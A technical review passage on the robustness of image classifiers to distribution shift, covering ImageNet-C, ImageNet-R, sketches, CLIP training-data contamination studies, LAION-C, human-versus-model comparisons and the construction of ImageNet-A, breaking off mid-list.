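In all three data comparisons, more images helped several times as much as the joint fit suggests, probably because the largest collections come from the web, and models trained on such collections tend to do worse for their size. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted web-crawled and other datasets separately, both lines fell by 4.4 points per tenfold increase in images, but the web line was about seven points higher. Pooling the two groups hides part of the benefit of more data of the same kind. Larger models mostly keep their advantage in the closer comparison, with one clear exception.

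Even these pairs are a poor substitute for an experiment, because models from different teams also differ in image resolution, length of training and many small choices of method, none of which were assigned at random. The 36 models belong to only fifteen families, so they are not 36 independent pieces of evidence, and the paper gives no error bars for its fits. A lower ASR also does not show effective robustness, since a larger model may just be a better classifier overall.

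### Training on the masks, and a comparison with people

Training on the alteration itself is one alternative if scale lowers ASR only slowly. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) ResNet-50, one of the models most vulnerable to the masks, for three passes through ImageNet with polygon masks on half the images. The resulting networks performed well on stronger masks and on masks with different shapes, densities and rotations. On two masks with shapes not used in training, their ASR stayed below 16%, compared with 39% and 47% for the original network.

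Networks trained on one colour scheme did much less well when the mask had different colours, and training on two schemes helped only in part. Accuracy on ordinary images also fell, from 80% to between 75% and 77%. A few days of targeted training can fix a weakness that a thousandfold increase in data might not, but the developer has to know what the weakness is.

The paper also tested six people on the strongest polygon mask, using 25 images at each of four strengths. The people and the models chose among the same ten easily distinguished classes.

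| | No mask | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (average of six) | 100% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 93.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 99.9% | 89.3% | 52.1% | 26.2% |
| ResNet-50 fine-tuned on masks | 99.9% | 99.1% | 97.4% | 87.2% |
| CLIP ViT-B | 99.3% | 96.3% | 87.4% | 69.1% |
| DINOv2-B | 100.0% | 99.3% | 95.8% | 86.5% |

In Zimmerli and colleagues' results, people outscored every model only under the heavy mask, where they beat the best model by six points. The fine-tuned ResNet-50 and DINOv2-B both beat the human average under the light mask, and the ResNet-50 also did so under the medium mask. These results contradict the paper's conclusion that people are more robust than the models at every strength. With 150 human answers at each strength, chance alone could shift the human score by about four points either way, and by more if all six people saw the same pictures.

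The test also left out DINOv2-G, the strongest model. With all 1,000 classes available, the heavy version of this mask makes DINOv2-B misclassify 60% of the images it classified correctly without the mask, compared with only 18% for DINOv2-G. It is quite possible that DINOv2-G would match people on the ten-class version. On LAION-C, a later set of new distortions, the best models matched or beat the people tested.

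### The case for scale

The most direct evidence that data matters comes from training the same model with the same method on different amounts of data. *TuringViT* (2026) reports such an experiment with a CLIP-style model, using between 20 million and 850 million image-caption pairs. Accuracy rose steadily without levelling off, and the gains were largest on ObjectNet and on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that an older network had misclassified. Each version made ten passes through its own training set, so the version with the most data also trained for over 40 times as many steps as the one with the least, and the results reflect both more data and more computation. Developers usually increase both together, but the experiment doesn't show what effect the extra images would have if the amount of training stayed the same.

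Large gains on hard tests are useful even when they are not effective robustness. On ImageNet-R, ASR is 56.5% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and 4.0% for SigLIP 2. Zimmerli and colleagues found that ASR falls much more steeply with more training data on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet-C. They suggest that large web collections already contain many artistic images but few pictures with the kind of noise and blur found in ImageNet-C.

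More data may also change which mistakes remain. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2023) sorts the errors of 962 models on ImageNet's validation images. The program first sets aside answers that are arguably right, such as naming a second object that is also in the picture. It then removes confusions between very similar classes, such as a French horn and a cornet, and errors with other recognisable causes, such as predicting "ski" from a ski mask and a mountain. It classes the remaining errors as severe.

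Among models with the same accuracy, those with larger pretraining sets made a smaller share of severe errors and a larger share of confusions between similar objects, such as a French horn and another brass instrument. This held across a wide range of accuracies, although Peychev and colleagues describe the effect as "rather modest". The program uses CLIP to judge whether a wrong answer resembles something in the image, so it could underestimate the severity of errors by models that represent images much as CLIP does. The test images are also ordinary ImageNet photographs, so the result concerns the severity of errors on familiar images. Still, confusing two brass instruments is less worrying than labelling a whistle as a perfume bottle, and top-1 accuracy counts these errors equally.

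Larger models and larger collections of similar data usually help, often by a lot, and they help with many kinds of image at once. A developer doesn't need to guess the weakness in advance, as the polygon masks require. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) advocate a different way of building classifiers in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, but even they write that little else had made significant progress against distribution shift. They add that more diverse training data works by making everything in-distribution. This explains why such data helps, and also why it may not help with kinds of image it still lacks.

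### Losing robustness in fine-tuning

People usually fine-tune a large pretrained model on a smaller dataset for their own task, which can undo the gains from pretraining on a larger one. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark*, measured this effect with eight OOD test sets related to ImageNet, including ObjectNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C. They fine-tuned a model on one of the eight, recorded how its accuracy changed on the other seven, and repeated this for each set. All the models had already learned ImageNet's classes, so they differed mainly in the data used to train them before that.

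These are the average changes for ViT-B/16, a standard mid-sized network:

| First training set | Approximate size | Fine-tuning the whole network | Training only the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | +1.3 points | +0.7 points |
| ImageNet-21K | 14 million | −5.5 points | −0.3 points |
| OpenAI's CLIP data | 400 million | −38.0 points | −2.0 points |
| LAION-2B | 2 billion | −38.1 points | −2.0 points |

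Before fine-tuning, the LAION model was far more robust than the ImageNet model, averaging about 60% accuracy on the eight sets against a little over 40%. After fine-tuning, it averaged about 22%, roughly half the ImageNet model's score.

Hwang and colleagues ruled out several possible causes. The LAION and OpenAI models learned the new images more slowly than the others, so they had not overfitted sooner. Fine-tuning on ImageNet's ordinary validation photographs caused a similar collapse, so cartoons and sketches were not the cause. Training on captions was not enough to explain it either. Among CLIP models built on ResNet-50, one pretrained on 15 million images lost 2.6 points and another pretrained on 12 million lost 7.1, but OpenAI's lost 24.1.

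When Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned a LAION model on varying numbers of images per ImageNet class, the smallest sets did the most harm, even to accuracy on ImageNet itself. Changing the learning rate or the length of training did not remove the effect. They do not explain why a larger pretraining set makes a model more fragile in this way.

Freezing the network and training only its last layer limited the loss to two points, though the model then usually learns the new task less well. Averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned models, a popular compromise, worked well for the ImageNet model but still left the LAION model 18 points down. A robustness score published for a pretrained model can't be applied to a fine-tuned version, so the developer needs to run the test again.

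### When a larger model does worse

The strong effect of model size among Zimmerli and colleagues' models also has exceptions, especially when the training set is small and fixed. Li, Kumar and Pathak compared ordinary classifiers with generative ones. An ordinary classifier learns p(y|x), the probability of each label given the image, and can stop at any cue that separates the classes. A generative classifier learns p(x|y), how probable the whole image is for each class, and then applies Bayes' rule:

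$$p(y|x) \propto p(x|y)\,p(y)$$

Researchers have used diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators, to classify images. They add random noise to an image, have the network estimate that noise once for each possible class, and choose the class that gives the best estimate. In a photo of an animal, the background alone can't determine the class, because the network also has to estimate the noise in the part showing the animal.

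On Camelyon17, the tumour dataset in which the test images come from a new hospital, this method raised OOD accuracy from 78.3% for a standard classifier to 90.8%. On Waterbirds, where the background is a deliberate shortcut, accuracy on the worst group of images rose from 32.2% to 79.4%. The method is slow, since a two-class decision took 200 runs of the network, and Li, Kumar and Pathak call this much computation impractical for now.

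Li, Kumar and Pathak then varied the size of both the ordinary and the generative classifiers. For ordinary classifiers, going from ResNet-50 to the much deeper ResNet-152 did not improve results on Waterbirds or Camelyon17. On a set of satellite images, only the first increase in size helped. Larger generative classifiers did better on the satellite images, both ID and OOD, but on Camelyon17 a small one was clearly more accurate at the new hospital than one 5.5 times its size. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, because the larger model had enough capacity to fit details of a limited training set that did not apply to the new hospital.

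The gains from size in DINOv2 and CLIP are consistent with this, because those models had hundreds of times more images to learn from. But someone with a few hundred thousand scans from three hospitals can't assume that the largest network they can train will be the safest at a fourth.

### Multimodal models in 2026

Many people now classify images by asking a multimodal model, such as GPT or Gemini, what a picture shows. These models have some of the largest training sets. Recent studies of them mostly test question answering, which also depends on language and reasoning, so the results can't be compared directly with scores on ImageNet-R or ObjectNet.

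*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a classification test. It tested ten models with yes-or-no questions about whether an image contained a given object, such as a car. The models scored 85% to 93% on ordinary image-object pairs and 58% to 69% on the hardest pairs, where guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o fell from 92.0% to 65.1%.

That drop is hard to attribute to unfamiliar images. The hard pairs are those for which both CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2, failed to match the object to the picture. Many involve small, partly hidden or incidental objects in photographs from well-known public datasets, so the images may be familiar to the models even though the pairs are difficult. The ten models are also from the generation of GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL, and newer models have since overtaken them.

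*Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), a collection of tasks aimed at weaknesses of multimodal models, shows how quickly such scores can become outdated. On three of its measures, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 35%, 60% and 60%, and the later Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66%, 82% and 84%. The benchmark doesn't test distribution shift, and the two models differ in more than size, but the gains suggest that GPT-4o's weaknesses may not persist in current models.

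Larger multimodal models are not reliably more stable than smaller ones of the same generation. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) compared four sizes of Qwen3-VL on university-level questions about images. Overlaying text on the image changed the 2-billion-parameter model's answer in 25% of cases, compared with 49% for the 4-billion model and 39% for both the 8- and 32-billion models. A changed answer is not always a new mistake, and a model that ignored the image would never change its answer, so part of the smallest model's stability may be worth little. *The Perceptual Observatory Characterizing Robustness and Grounding in MLLMs* (2025) also found uneven gains with altered images. An earlier Qwen model improved between 3 and 7 billion parameters, then fell back sharply at 72 billion. The paper's explanation is that enlarging the language part of a model does little for vision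 unless the part that processes images develops with it.

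## Test sets that stop being unfamiliar as training data grows

SigLIP 2, which was trained on 10 billion captioned web images, classifies the artistic images in ImageNet-R far more accurately than a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. It may be much better at recognising objects in an unfamiliar style, or its training set may include so many paintings and cartoons that the style is familiar. We can't determine which from the scores. Several well-known robustness tests have the same problem, because researchers designed them around 2019 to be unlike ImageNet, and the web contains many kinds of image that ImageNet lacks.

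### Three tests designed around ImageNet

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet validation photographs damaged with software. It has 15 corruptions in four groups: noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and digital effects (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each corruption has five severities, so every photograph has 75 damaged versions. The paper also includes one spare corruption for each group, bringing the total to the 19 that Zimmerli and colleagues used.

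Some corruptions do more harm than others. Fog often hides the object, while a change of brightness rarely does. To put them on a common scale, the benchmark divides a classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, an early and much weaker network. If $E^{f}_{s,c}$ is the error rate of classifier f on corruption c at severity s, its corruption error is

$$CE^{f}_{c} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{f}_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{AlexNet}_{s,c}}$$

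If a classifier's five error rates on fog add up to 200 points and AlexNet's add up to 400, the classifier's corruption error for fog is 50%. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of this error over the 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and ResNet-50 scored 76.7%.

A classifier may have a low mCE only because it is more accurate in general. ResNet-50 made 55% as many errors as AlexNet on undamaged photographs (23.9% against 43.5%), and its lead was smaller on damaged ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also measured how much each network's error rate rose from undamaged to damaged photographs, and found almost no progress from AlexNet to ResNet on this measure. Effective robustness later addressed the same concern.

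"Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations" asked researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions in its ImageNet-C test set, but allowed other distortions. The aim was to test how a classifier copes with damage absent from its training data, and this rule seemed enough for a network trained only on ImageNet.

The other two tests change the style of the image. ImageNet's organisers had asked crowd workers for "photos only, no painting, no drawings". For ImageNet-R, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, instead collected what they called renditions. They searched mainly on Flickr for class names combined with words such as "cartoon", "origami" and "tattoo". Crowd workers picked out the correct results, and graduate students checked them again. A ResNet-50 misclassified 63.9% of the renditions, compared with 7.9% of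 ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes.

*Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, a set of about 50,000 black-and-white sketches covering the same classes as ImageNet's validation set. Early networks did poorly on it. An AlexNet trained on ImageNet got 12.0% right, and the paper's training method, which discourages a network from relying on local texture, raised this to 13.1%. *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* (2020) reached 18.1% by randomly changing the texture of the training images.

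Hendrycks and colleagues had already noticed that such a test can become less informative when the training set contains similar images. Pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21K lowered the ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R by only about one percentage point. Pretraining another network on roughly a billion Instagram images could help, but they did not count this as evidence for pretraining, because Instagram has renditions and ImageNet excludes them.

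### Training on something that looks like the test

A test set can become familiar even if nobody trains on its images. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) showed this for data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of the training images. By then augmentation had greatly improved results on ImageNet-C, and the people who designed the augmentations had usually left out the 15 corruptions that ImageNet-C uses.

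In a small experiment, Mintun and colleagues trained networks with several kinds of augmentation and tested them on motion blur, which none of the training images contained. Colour changes did not help, but geometric changes such as shifting the image did. The augmentation method overlays several altered copies of each image, and an image overlaid with shifted copies of itself looks blurred.

To measure this kind of resemblance, they passed images through an ordinarily trained network before and after an alteration and recorded the average change in its last hidden layer. Call that change f(a) for an augmentation a, and $\bar{f}(c)$ for the average example of corruption c. The distance between a training scheme and a corruption is then the distance from the corruption to the nearest augmentation in a large sample A from the scheme:

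$$d = \min_{a \in A} \lVert f(a) - \bar{f}(c) \rVert$$

They computed this distance for 512 combinations of nine basic augmentations and trained a network with each. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so combinations closer to a corruption tended to produce fewer errors on it.

The formula uses the nearest augmentation instead of the average one because a few similar training examples were enough to keep error low. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the mixture was impulse noise. If web-scale training works the same way, a tiny share of blurred and noisy pictures in a collection could make ImageNet-C familiar.

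They then wrote 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that the new set, called ImageNet-C̄ ("C-bar"), was about as hard for an ordinary network as ImageNet-C. The table gives error rates for a ResNet-50.

| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C̄ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
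| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, cut errors by 8.8 points on ImageNet-C, which includes three kinds of noise, but by only 1.1 points on the new set. AugMix, which combines many simple alterations, kept more than half of its gain on the new set. So augmentation can improve robustness to unfamiliar corruptions, but ImageNet-C scores overestimate the improvement, by an amount that varies between methods. The problem remains, since *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still describes augmentation as a dominant approach to corruption robustness and lists ImageNet-C among the field's benchmarks.

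Mintun and colleagues also tested a larger network trained on Instagram pictures. Its error was 38.1% on ImageNet-C and 39.2% on the new set, so it kept nearly all of its advantage over the ordinary ResNet-50. Part of that advantage may come from the network's size. But if the network had scored well on ImageNet-C mainly because its training pictures had similar damage, its error should have risen more on the new corruptions, unless those are also common on Instagram.

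### CLIP without near-duplicates

The question became more pressing when versions of CLIP scored far higher than earlier models on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) first considered the simplest possible explanation, that the training set contained the test images or very similar ones.

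Near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images were found in LAION-400M, the 400-million-image version of LAION, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. The model's accuracy was also higher on sketches that were more similar to its training images. It classified 35% of sketches correctly when no training image closely resembled them, and up to 69% when the training set contained a duplicate.

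To find out how much this mattered, they removed the suspicious images and trained again. They measured the similarity s of two images by the angle between the vectors that an existing CLIP model gives them. For each test image t, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and then deleted every LAION image x that was closer still:

$$s(t, x) > \max_{z \in \text{ImageNet}} s(t, z)$$

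The starting collection was about 200 million LAION images, already free of internal duplicates, plus ImageNet's training images. A filtering rule then removed images so that the remaining collection was, by the rule's measure of similarity, as unlike the test set as ImageNet is. For ImageNet-Sketch, the rule removed 8.3 million images, and accuracy fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. For ImageNet-R, it removed 5.7 million, and accuracy fell from 72.9% to 69.5%.

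These losses are small compared with CLIP's lead. A model trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would be expected to get about 14% of the sketches right. Near-duplicates therefore explain little of the lead, which the 2023 paper attributed to the scale and diversity of CLIP's training data.

But the rule only removes pictures that are too close to a particular test image. If the test set has a sketch of a dog, the rule may delete other sketches of dogs and leave plenty of sketches of cats, chairs and lorries. Mayilvahanan and colleagues pointed this out themselves, noting that measuring CLIP's true OOD accuracy would require deleting every sketch. They doubted that anyone could define exactly what counts as one. It is unclear, for example, whether a tattoo counts, or a small drawing on a mug in an ordinary photograph.

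### CLIP without drawings and paintings

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes sample contamination, where the training set contains copies of test images, from domain contamination, where it contains images of the same kind even though none is a copy. The paper attempts to remove domain contamination, which is much harder than removing copies because it requires deciding what kind of image each of 200 million pictures is.

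The researchers classified images by texture. An image counts as natural if it preserves fine-grained texture, as a photograph does even when it is grainy or has a watermark. It counts as a rendition if its textures are flat or simplified, as in most sketches, paintings and graphics. Mixed cases, such as a tattoo on a clearly visible arm, count as ambiguous. One researcher sorted 19,000 LAION images by these rules. When two others relabelled 3,000 of them, the majority label matched the original 93% of the time.

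They used 13,000 of these labels and a large CLIP model to train domain classifiers, which sort images by kind instead of by the object they show. They kept only confident decisions, setting the thresholds so that 98% of the images classified as natural were natural, and did the same for renditions. These strict thresholds left 64% of the collection unassigned. The classifiers found 57 million natural images, which became LAION-Natural, and 16 million renditions. At the same thresholds, at least 7.9% of the LAION images were renditions, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. The collection that the 2023 study had pruned for all its test sets still held at least 11 million renditions.

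The test sets needed cleaning as well. In a hand-checked sample of 1,000 images from ImageNet-R, 22 were natural images and 119 were ambiguous. Cleaning reduced ImageNet-R from 30,000 images to about 16,000.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained the same small CLIP model from scratch on different sets of about 57 million images. The table shows its average accuracy on five cleaned test sets of photographs and seven of renditions.

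| Training set | Photographs | Drawings, paintings and other renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million photographs swapped for renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| LAION-Natural with 16 million swapped | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in training, the model lost more than half of its accuracy on them but none on photographs, apart from a slight drop on the uncleaned ones (36.9%, against 37.6% with the random sample). Putting renditions back restored all of the lost accuracy. This is the most convincing part of the experiment, because LAION-Natural also lacks the ambiguous images, and their absence could otherwise have explained the loss. The mixed sets, which include renditions but not the ambiguous images, do as well as the random sample.

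The researchers did not control which objects appear in the two collections, so some of the benefit may come from renditions showing more of the tested classes. The filter is also imperfect. In a second labelled sample, about 5% of the images it classified as natural were not, which would be nearly three million of the 57 million. Most of these may be ambiguous rather than clearly drawings, but even a few examples can have a large effect, so the 17.8% may still be too high.

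This accuracy is also well above chance, which is under 1% on these test sets, so training on photographs evidently helps a model classify drawings. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that a model trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions added to its training data to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

The 2023 and 2024 results are compatible, although the 2024 paper presents its result as a direct challenge to the earlier one. CLIP can recognise a dog in a sketch without training on a sketch of that particular dog or anything very like it, but it does seem to need training on many sketches of some kind. On ordinary photographs from other test sets, such as ObjectNet, the model trained on LAION-Natural had as much effective robustness as one trained on all of LAION, but it had much less on renditions. This agrees with Shi and colleagues' finding that most of CLIP's effective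 robustness on sketches disappeared once LAION counted as a familiar source.

The result is less certain for today's largest models. On most rendition sets, the photographs-only model scored about 40% as high as its counterpart, and this ratio barely changed between 4 million and 57 million training images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect it to stay the same at larger scales. But SigLIP 2's training set has about 175 times as many images as LAION-Natural, and the researchers varied only the amount of data, not the size of the network.

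### Familiarity measured through the model

Few people can retrain CLIP, and many developers keep their training data private. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) looked for a measure that requires only the model. They study domain generalisation, in which researchers fine-tune a model on several kinds of image, such as sketches and product photographs, and test it on a kind they held back. Recent methods start from CLIP and score much better than older ones. The improvement could come from the methods themselves or just from starting with CLIP, whose pretraining may already have covered the held-back kind.

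Teterwak and colleagues compared two predictors of whether a fine-tuned model would classify a test image correctly. The first was the similarity between the test image and its nearest neighbour in LAION-400M, as in the 2023 study. The second, which they call the alignment score, is computed without searching the training set. It is the similarity, before any fine-tuning, between CLIP's vector for the image and its vector for the correct label, such as "a photo of a dog". Similarity to the nearest neighbour was a weak predictor, whereas the alignment score was a strong one, with accuracy close to zero for the lowest-scoring images and almost perfect for the highest-scoring.

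They then used the score to split five standard datasets. They discarded images below 0.15, where too many labels were wrong, and above 0.4, where the picture often had the answer written on it, and divided the rest at 0.21. These are average accuracies on the two parts:

| Model | Well aligned | Poorly aligned |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| CLIPood, a recent fine-tuning method | 84.7% | 57.1% |
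| Model that also trained on the held-back kind | 91.0% | 75.8% |

Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly exploit what pretraining already provides. The gap between CLIPood and the model in the last row supports this, since it is about 6 points on well-aligned images and 19 on the others. The worst case is a dataset of wild animals photographed by automatic cameras. CLIPood scored 19.9% on its poorly aligned images, while a model trained on the held-back kind of image scored 83.2%, so the images are recognisable but CLIPood hasn't learned to recognise them.

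However, the split doesn't show which images were absent from pretraining, although the paper calls the two parts "in-pretraining" and "out-of-pretraining". Since CLIP picks the most similar label, a low score for the correct one largely means that CLIP gets the image wrong. An image can score low because nothing like it was in the training set, or because the object is small and surrounded by other things, which Teterwak and colleagues found to be common. Even the model trained on the held-back kind was 15 points worse on the poorly aligned part. CLIPood improved on plain CLIP by 9 points on the poorly aligned images and 6 on the others, so fine-tuning added something where pretraining was weak. The score is an easy way to find images that a CLIP-based system will struggle with, but it doesn't test for domain contamination.

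### LAION-C

The alternative to removing familiar images from the training set is to invent test images that are unlikely to be in it. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, did this as a replacement for ImageNet-C. They argue that blur, noise and compression are so common online that a model trained on the web has already met them. They designed six distortions that should be rare even there:

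- Mosaic cuts the picture into tiles and replaces each with a different photograph of about the same average colour.
- Glitched shifts blocks of the picture sideways, separates the colour channels and adds horizontal lines.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture as short, bent strokes, each in the average colour of the area it covers.
- Geometric shapes scatters 150 to 1,000 squares, circles, stars and other figures over the picture.
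- Stickers covers it with 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs.
- Luminance checkerboard divides it into a 14-by-14 grid and makes neighbouring cells lighter and darker.

Li and colleagues gave each of the six distortions five strengths, from nearly harmless to so severe that either people or a mid-sized network could only guess. They applied every distortion at every strength to 4,368 ImageNet validation photographs, producing 131,040 test images. To allow a comparison with people, they used 16 broad classes, such as bird, boat and tool, so guessing would score about 6%.

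The LAION-C paper gives three pieces of evidence that its images are less familiar than those of ImageNet-C. Searching LAION for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions easily turned up pictures with similar damage. Models that all scored well on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C scored much lower on LAION-C, and their scores varied much more. LAION-C is also farther from LAION than ImageNet-C is, at about 70 versus 40 on a standard measure of distance that compares the average and spread of two image collections' features in a CLIP model.

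LAION-C is probably less familiar than ImageNet-C to a web-trained model, which is roughly what Li and colleagues claim, but the evidence doesn't show that it is completely new. The search shows that ImageNet-C is familiar, without ruling out that LAION-C is too. Photographic mosaics and glitch art are established genres, so the web surely has some similar pictures, and Mintun and colleagues found that a small share can be enough. LAION-C's difficulty is weak evidence that it is unfamiliar, because Li and colleagues picked distortions that gave models trouble in early trials and then tuned their strength. The distance measure may also partly reflect how badly a distortion damages the picture.

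ImageNet-C still has some value for comparing models. Among 40 models that did reasonably well on it, the rank correlation with LAION-C (Kendall's tau) was 0.66, so about five in six pairs of models were in the same order on both tests.

A test can also be hard because the distortion has destroyed the information needed to classify the image. To check this, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP-based model on 336,000 ImageNet training images with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines, from 69.8% to 96.8% on glitched images and from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics, while accuracy on undamaged photographs barely changed. The exception was the strongest stickers, where accuracy was still only 14.3%. Most of the distorted images therefore contain enough information to classify them, though the fine-tuned model may have relied on cues that people wouldn't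 use.

The same experiment shows how quickly LAION-C could stop being a useful test. Li and colleagues have published the images and the evaluation code, and ask others not to train on the images except for analysis. A model trained on them, whether deliberately or because the files were collected from the web, gets a high score that doesn't measure robustness. This is one reason to keep some tests private.

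### People and models on LAION-C

Li and colleagues tested 58 models and 19 university students. The students sat in a dark cabin, saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Each classified 600 pictures, for 11,400 trials in total, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. They practised on other distortions so that they would not get used to the ones in the test.

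The table compares them with the best of the 18 models for which the paper lists full results, averaged over the five strengths.

| Distortion | Best model | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 53.6% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
| Glitched | 78.2% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| Vertical lines | 58.2% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 98.6% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
| Geometric shapes | 81.0% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
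| Stickers | 53.4% | 35.7% | 29.1% |

The strongest model overall, a giant version of the EVA network, averaged 67.5%. The best people averaged 55.2% and all people 47.0%, while a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 19.9%. On a smaller sample of the images, GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%. Newer models have long since replaced both, so these figures only show how models performed in 2024.

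The first three rows are best treated as a tie. Each person appears to have seen only two of the six distortions, with about 300 pictures of each, so chance alone could move an individual's score by five or six points. The "best person" is also the top scorer among only about six people per distortion.

The models appear to have an enormous lead over people on stickers and geometric shapes, but its size is doubtful because two of the paper's tables are inconsistent. The large CLIP-based model before fine-tuning scores 64.4% on shapes and 24.6% on stickers in one table, but its scores in the other average about 12% and 45%. Without these two distortions, EVA-02, the second-best model overall, averages 70.9% on the other four, against 63.9% for the best people. The best models therefore still match or beat people, but their lead on those four comes entirely from the checkerboard.

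Models and people reach their scores in different ways. Li and colleagues measured how often a model and a person were right or wrong on the same pictures, beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of pictures on which both were right or both were wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated. If each gets 60% right, they should agree on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of pictures by chance. If they agree on 64%, κ is 0.25. κ would be 1 if they made mistakes on exactly the same pictures. The models' values were all below about 0.45.

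One likely reason is that models use the background. The strongest stickers cover about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that models then identify it from the parts of its surroundings that they can see. This raises the score, but the same kind of shortcut makes a classifier fail to recognize a cow on a beach. People may also have scored lower because of the time limit, since a heavily distorted picture can take more than two and a half seconds to recognize.

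### Weighing the two results

The retraining experiment suggests that CLIP handles drawings because its training set contains drawings. LAION-C suggests that the best models handle distortions that are rare or absent in their training data about as well as people do. At least three differences between the studies could explain why their results seem to conflict.

One is the size of the model. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained a small CLIP network that processes images in patches of 32 by 32 pixels. Li and colleagues tested a network of the same type, pretrained on 2 billion LAION images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. It scored 36.4% on LAION-C, well below the average person's 47.1%, so the sort of model that failed on drawings doesn't match people on LAION-C either. A much larger network with the same kind of pretraining scored 57.3%. But a mid-sized network with finer patches matched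 the average person without that pretraining, after training on the 14 million images of ImageNet-21K.

How models compare with people also depends on the kind of shift. Every LAION-C image is a distorted ImageNet photograph. Models did much better than people on stickers, shapes and checkerboards, which leave pieces of the photograph with their texture intact. The best models only matched people on mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, which destroy the texture, as a drawing does. A sketch differs even more from the original photographs because no part of it comes from a photograph.

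Finally, the models were trained differently. Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed one kind of image from the training data and changed little else. Li and colleagues tested models trained on their full datasets, and nearly all of these models had also trained on labelled photographs from ImageNet, the source of the pictures that were distorted for the test. These models also had to choose among only 16 classes instead of hundreds.

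The retraining experiment is much stronger evidence about what causes CLIP's success on drawings, because it changed the suspected cause and the effect largely disappeared. It does not show that larger models depend equally on familiar kinds of image, and LAION-C gives some reason to think they don't, at least for damaged photographs. Settling this would require training a model as large as EVA on billions of photographs and no drawings, then testing it on drawings.

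## Searching for images that a model gets wrong

Researchers can build a hard test from ordinary photographs, without distortions or drawings, by collecting a very large number of pictures, running a classifier on all of them and keeping the ones it gets wrong. This is called adversarial filtering, and the classifier used to select the images is called the proxy model. Researchers don't have to guess its weaknesses in advance. The method reliably produces tests with very low scores, but the scores depend on the choice of proxy as well as on the images, so they are easy to misread.

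### ImageNet-A

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, took the idea from language research and used it to build ImageNet-A. They first chose 200 ImageNet classes for which a mistake would be hard to excuse. Mixing up Norwich and Norfolk terriers says little against a classifier, but calling a Persian cat a candle does. They left out classes that overlap, such as "bee" and "honeycomb", and classes that had changed a lot since 2012, such as "iPod". Then they did the following:

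1. They downloaded pictures of each class from iNaturalist (a site for sharing wildlife observations), Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo, relying on users' labels and tags.
2. They ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each picture, and deleted the picture if either network got any crop right.
3. They also deleted it if either network gave the correct class more than 15% confidence.
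4. They kept at most 15 examples of any one confusion, because some, such as Persian cat for lynx, were very common.
5. Graduate students, who had memorised the classes, picked out clear pictures that showed only one of them.

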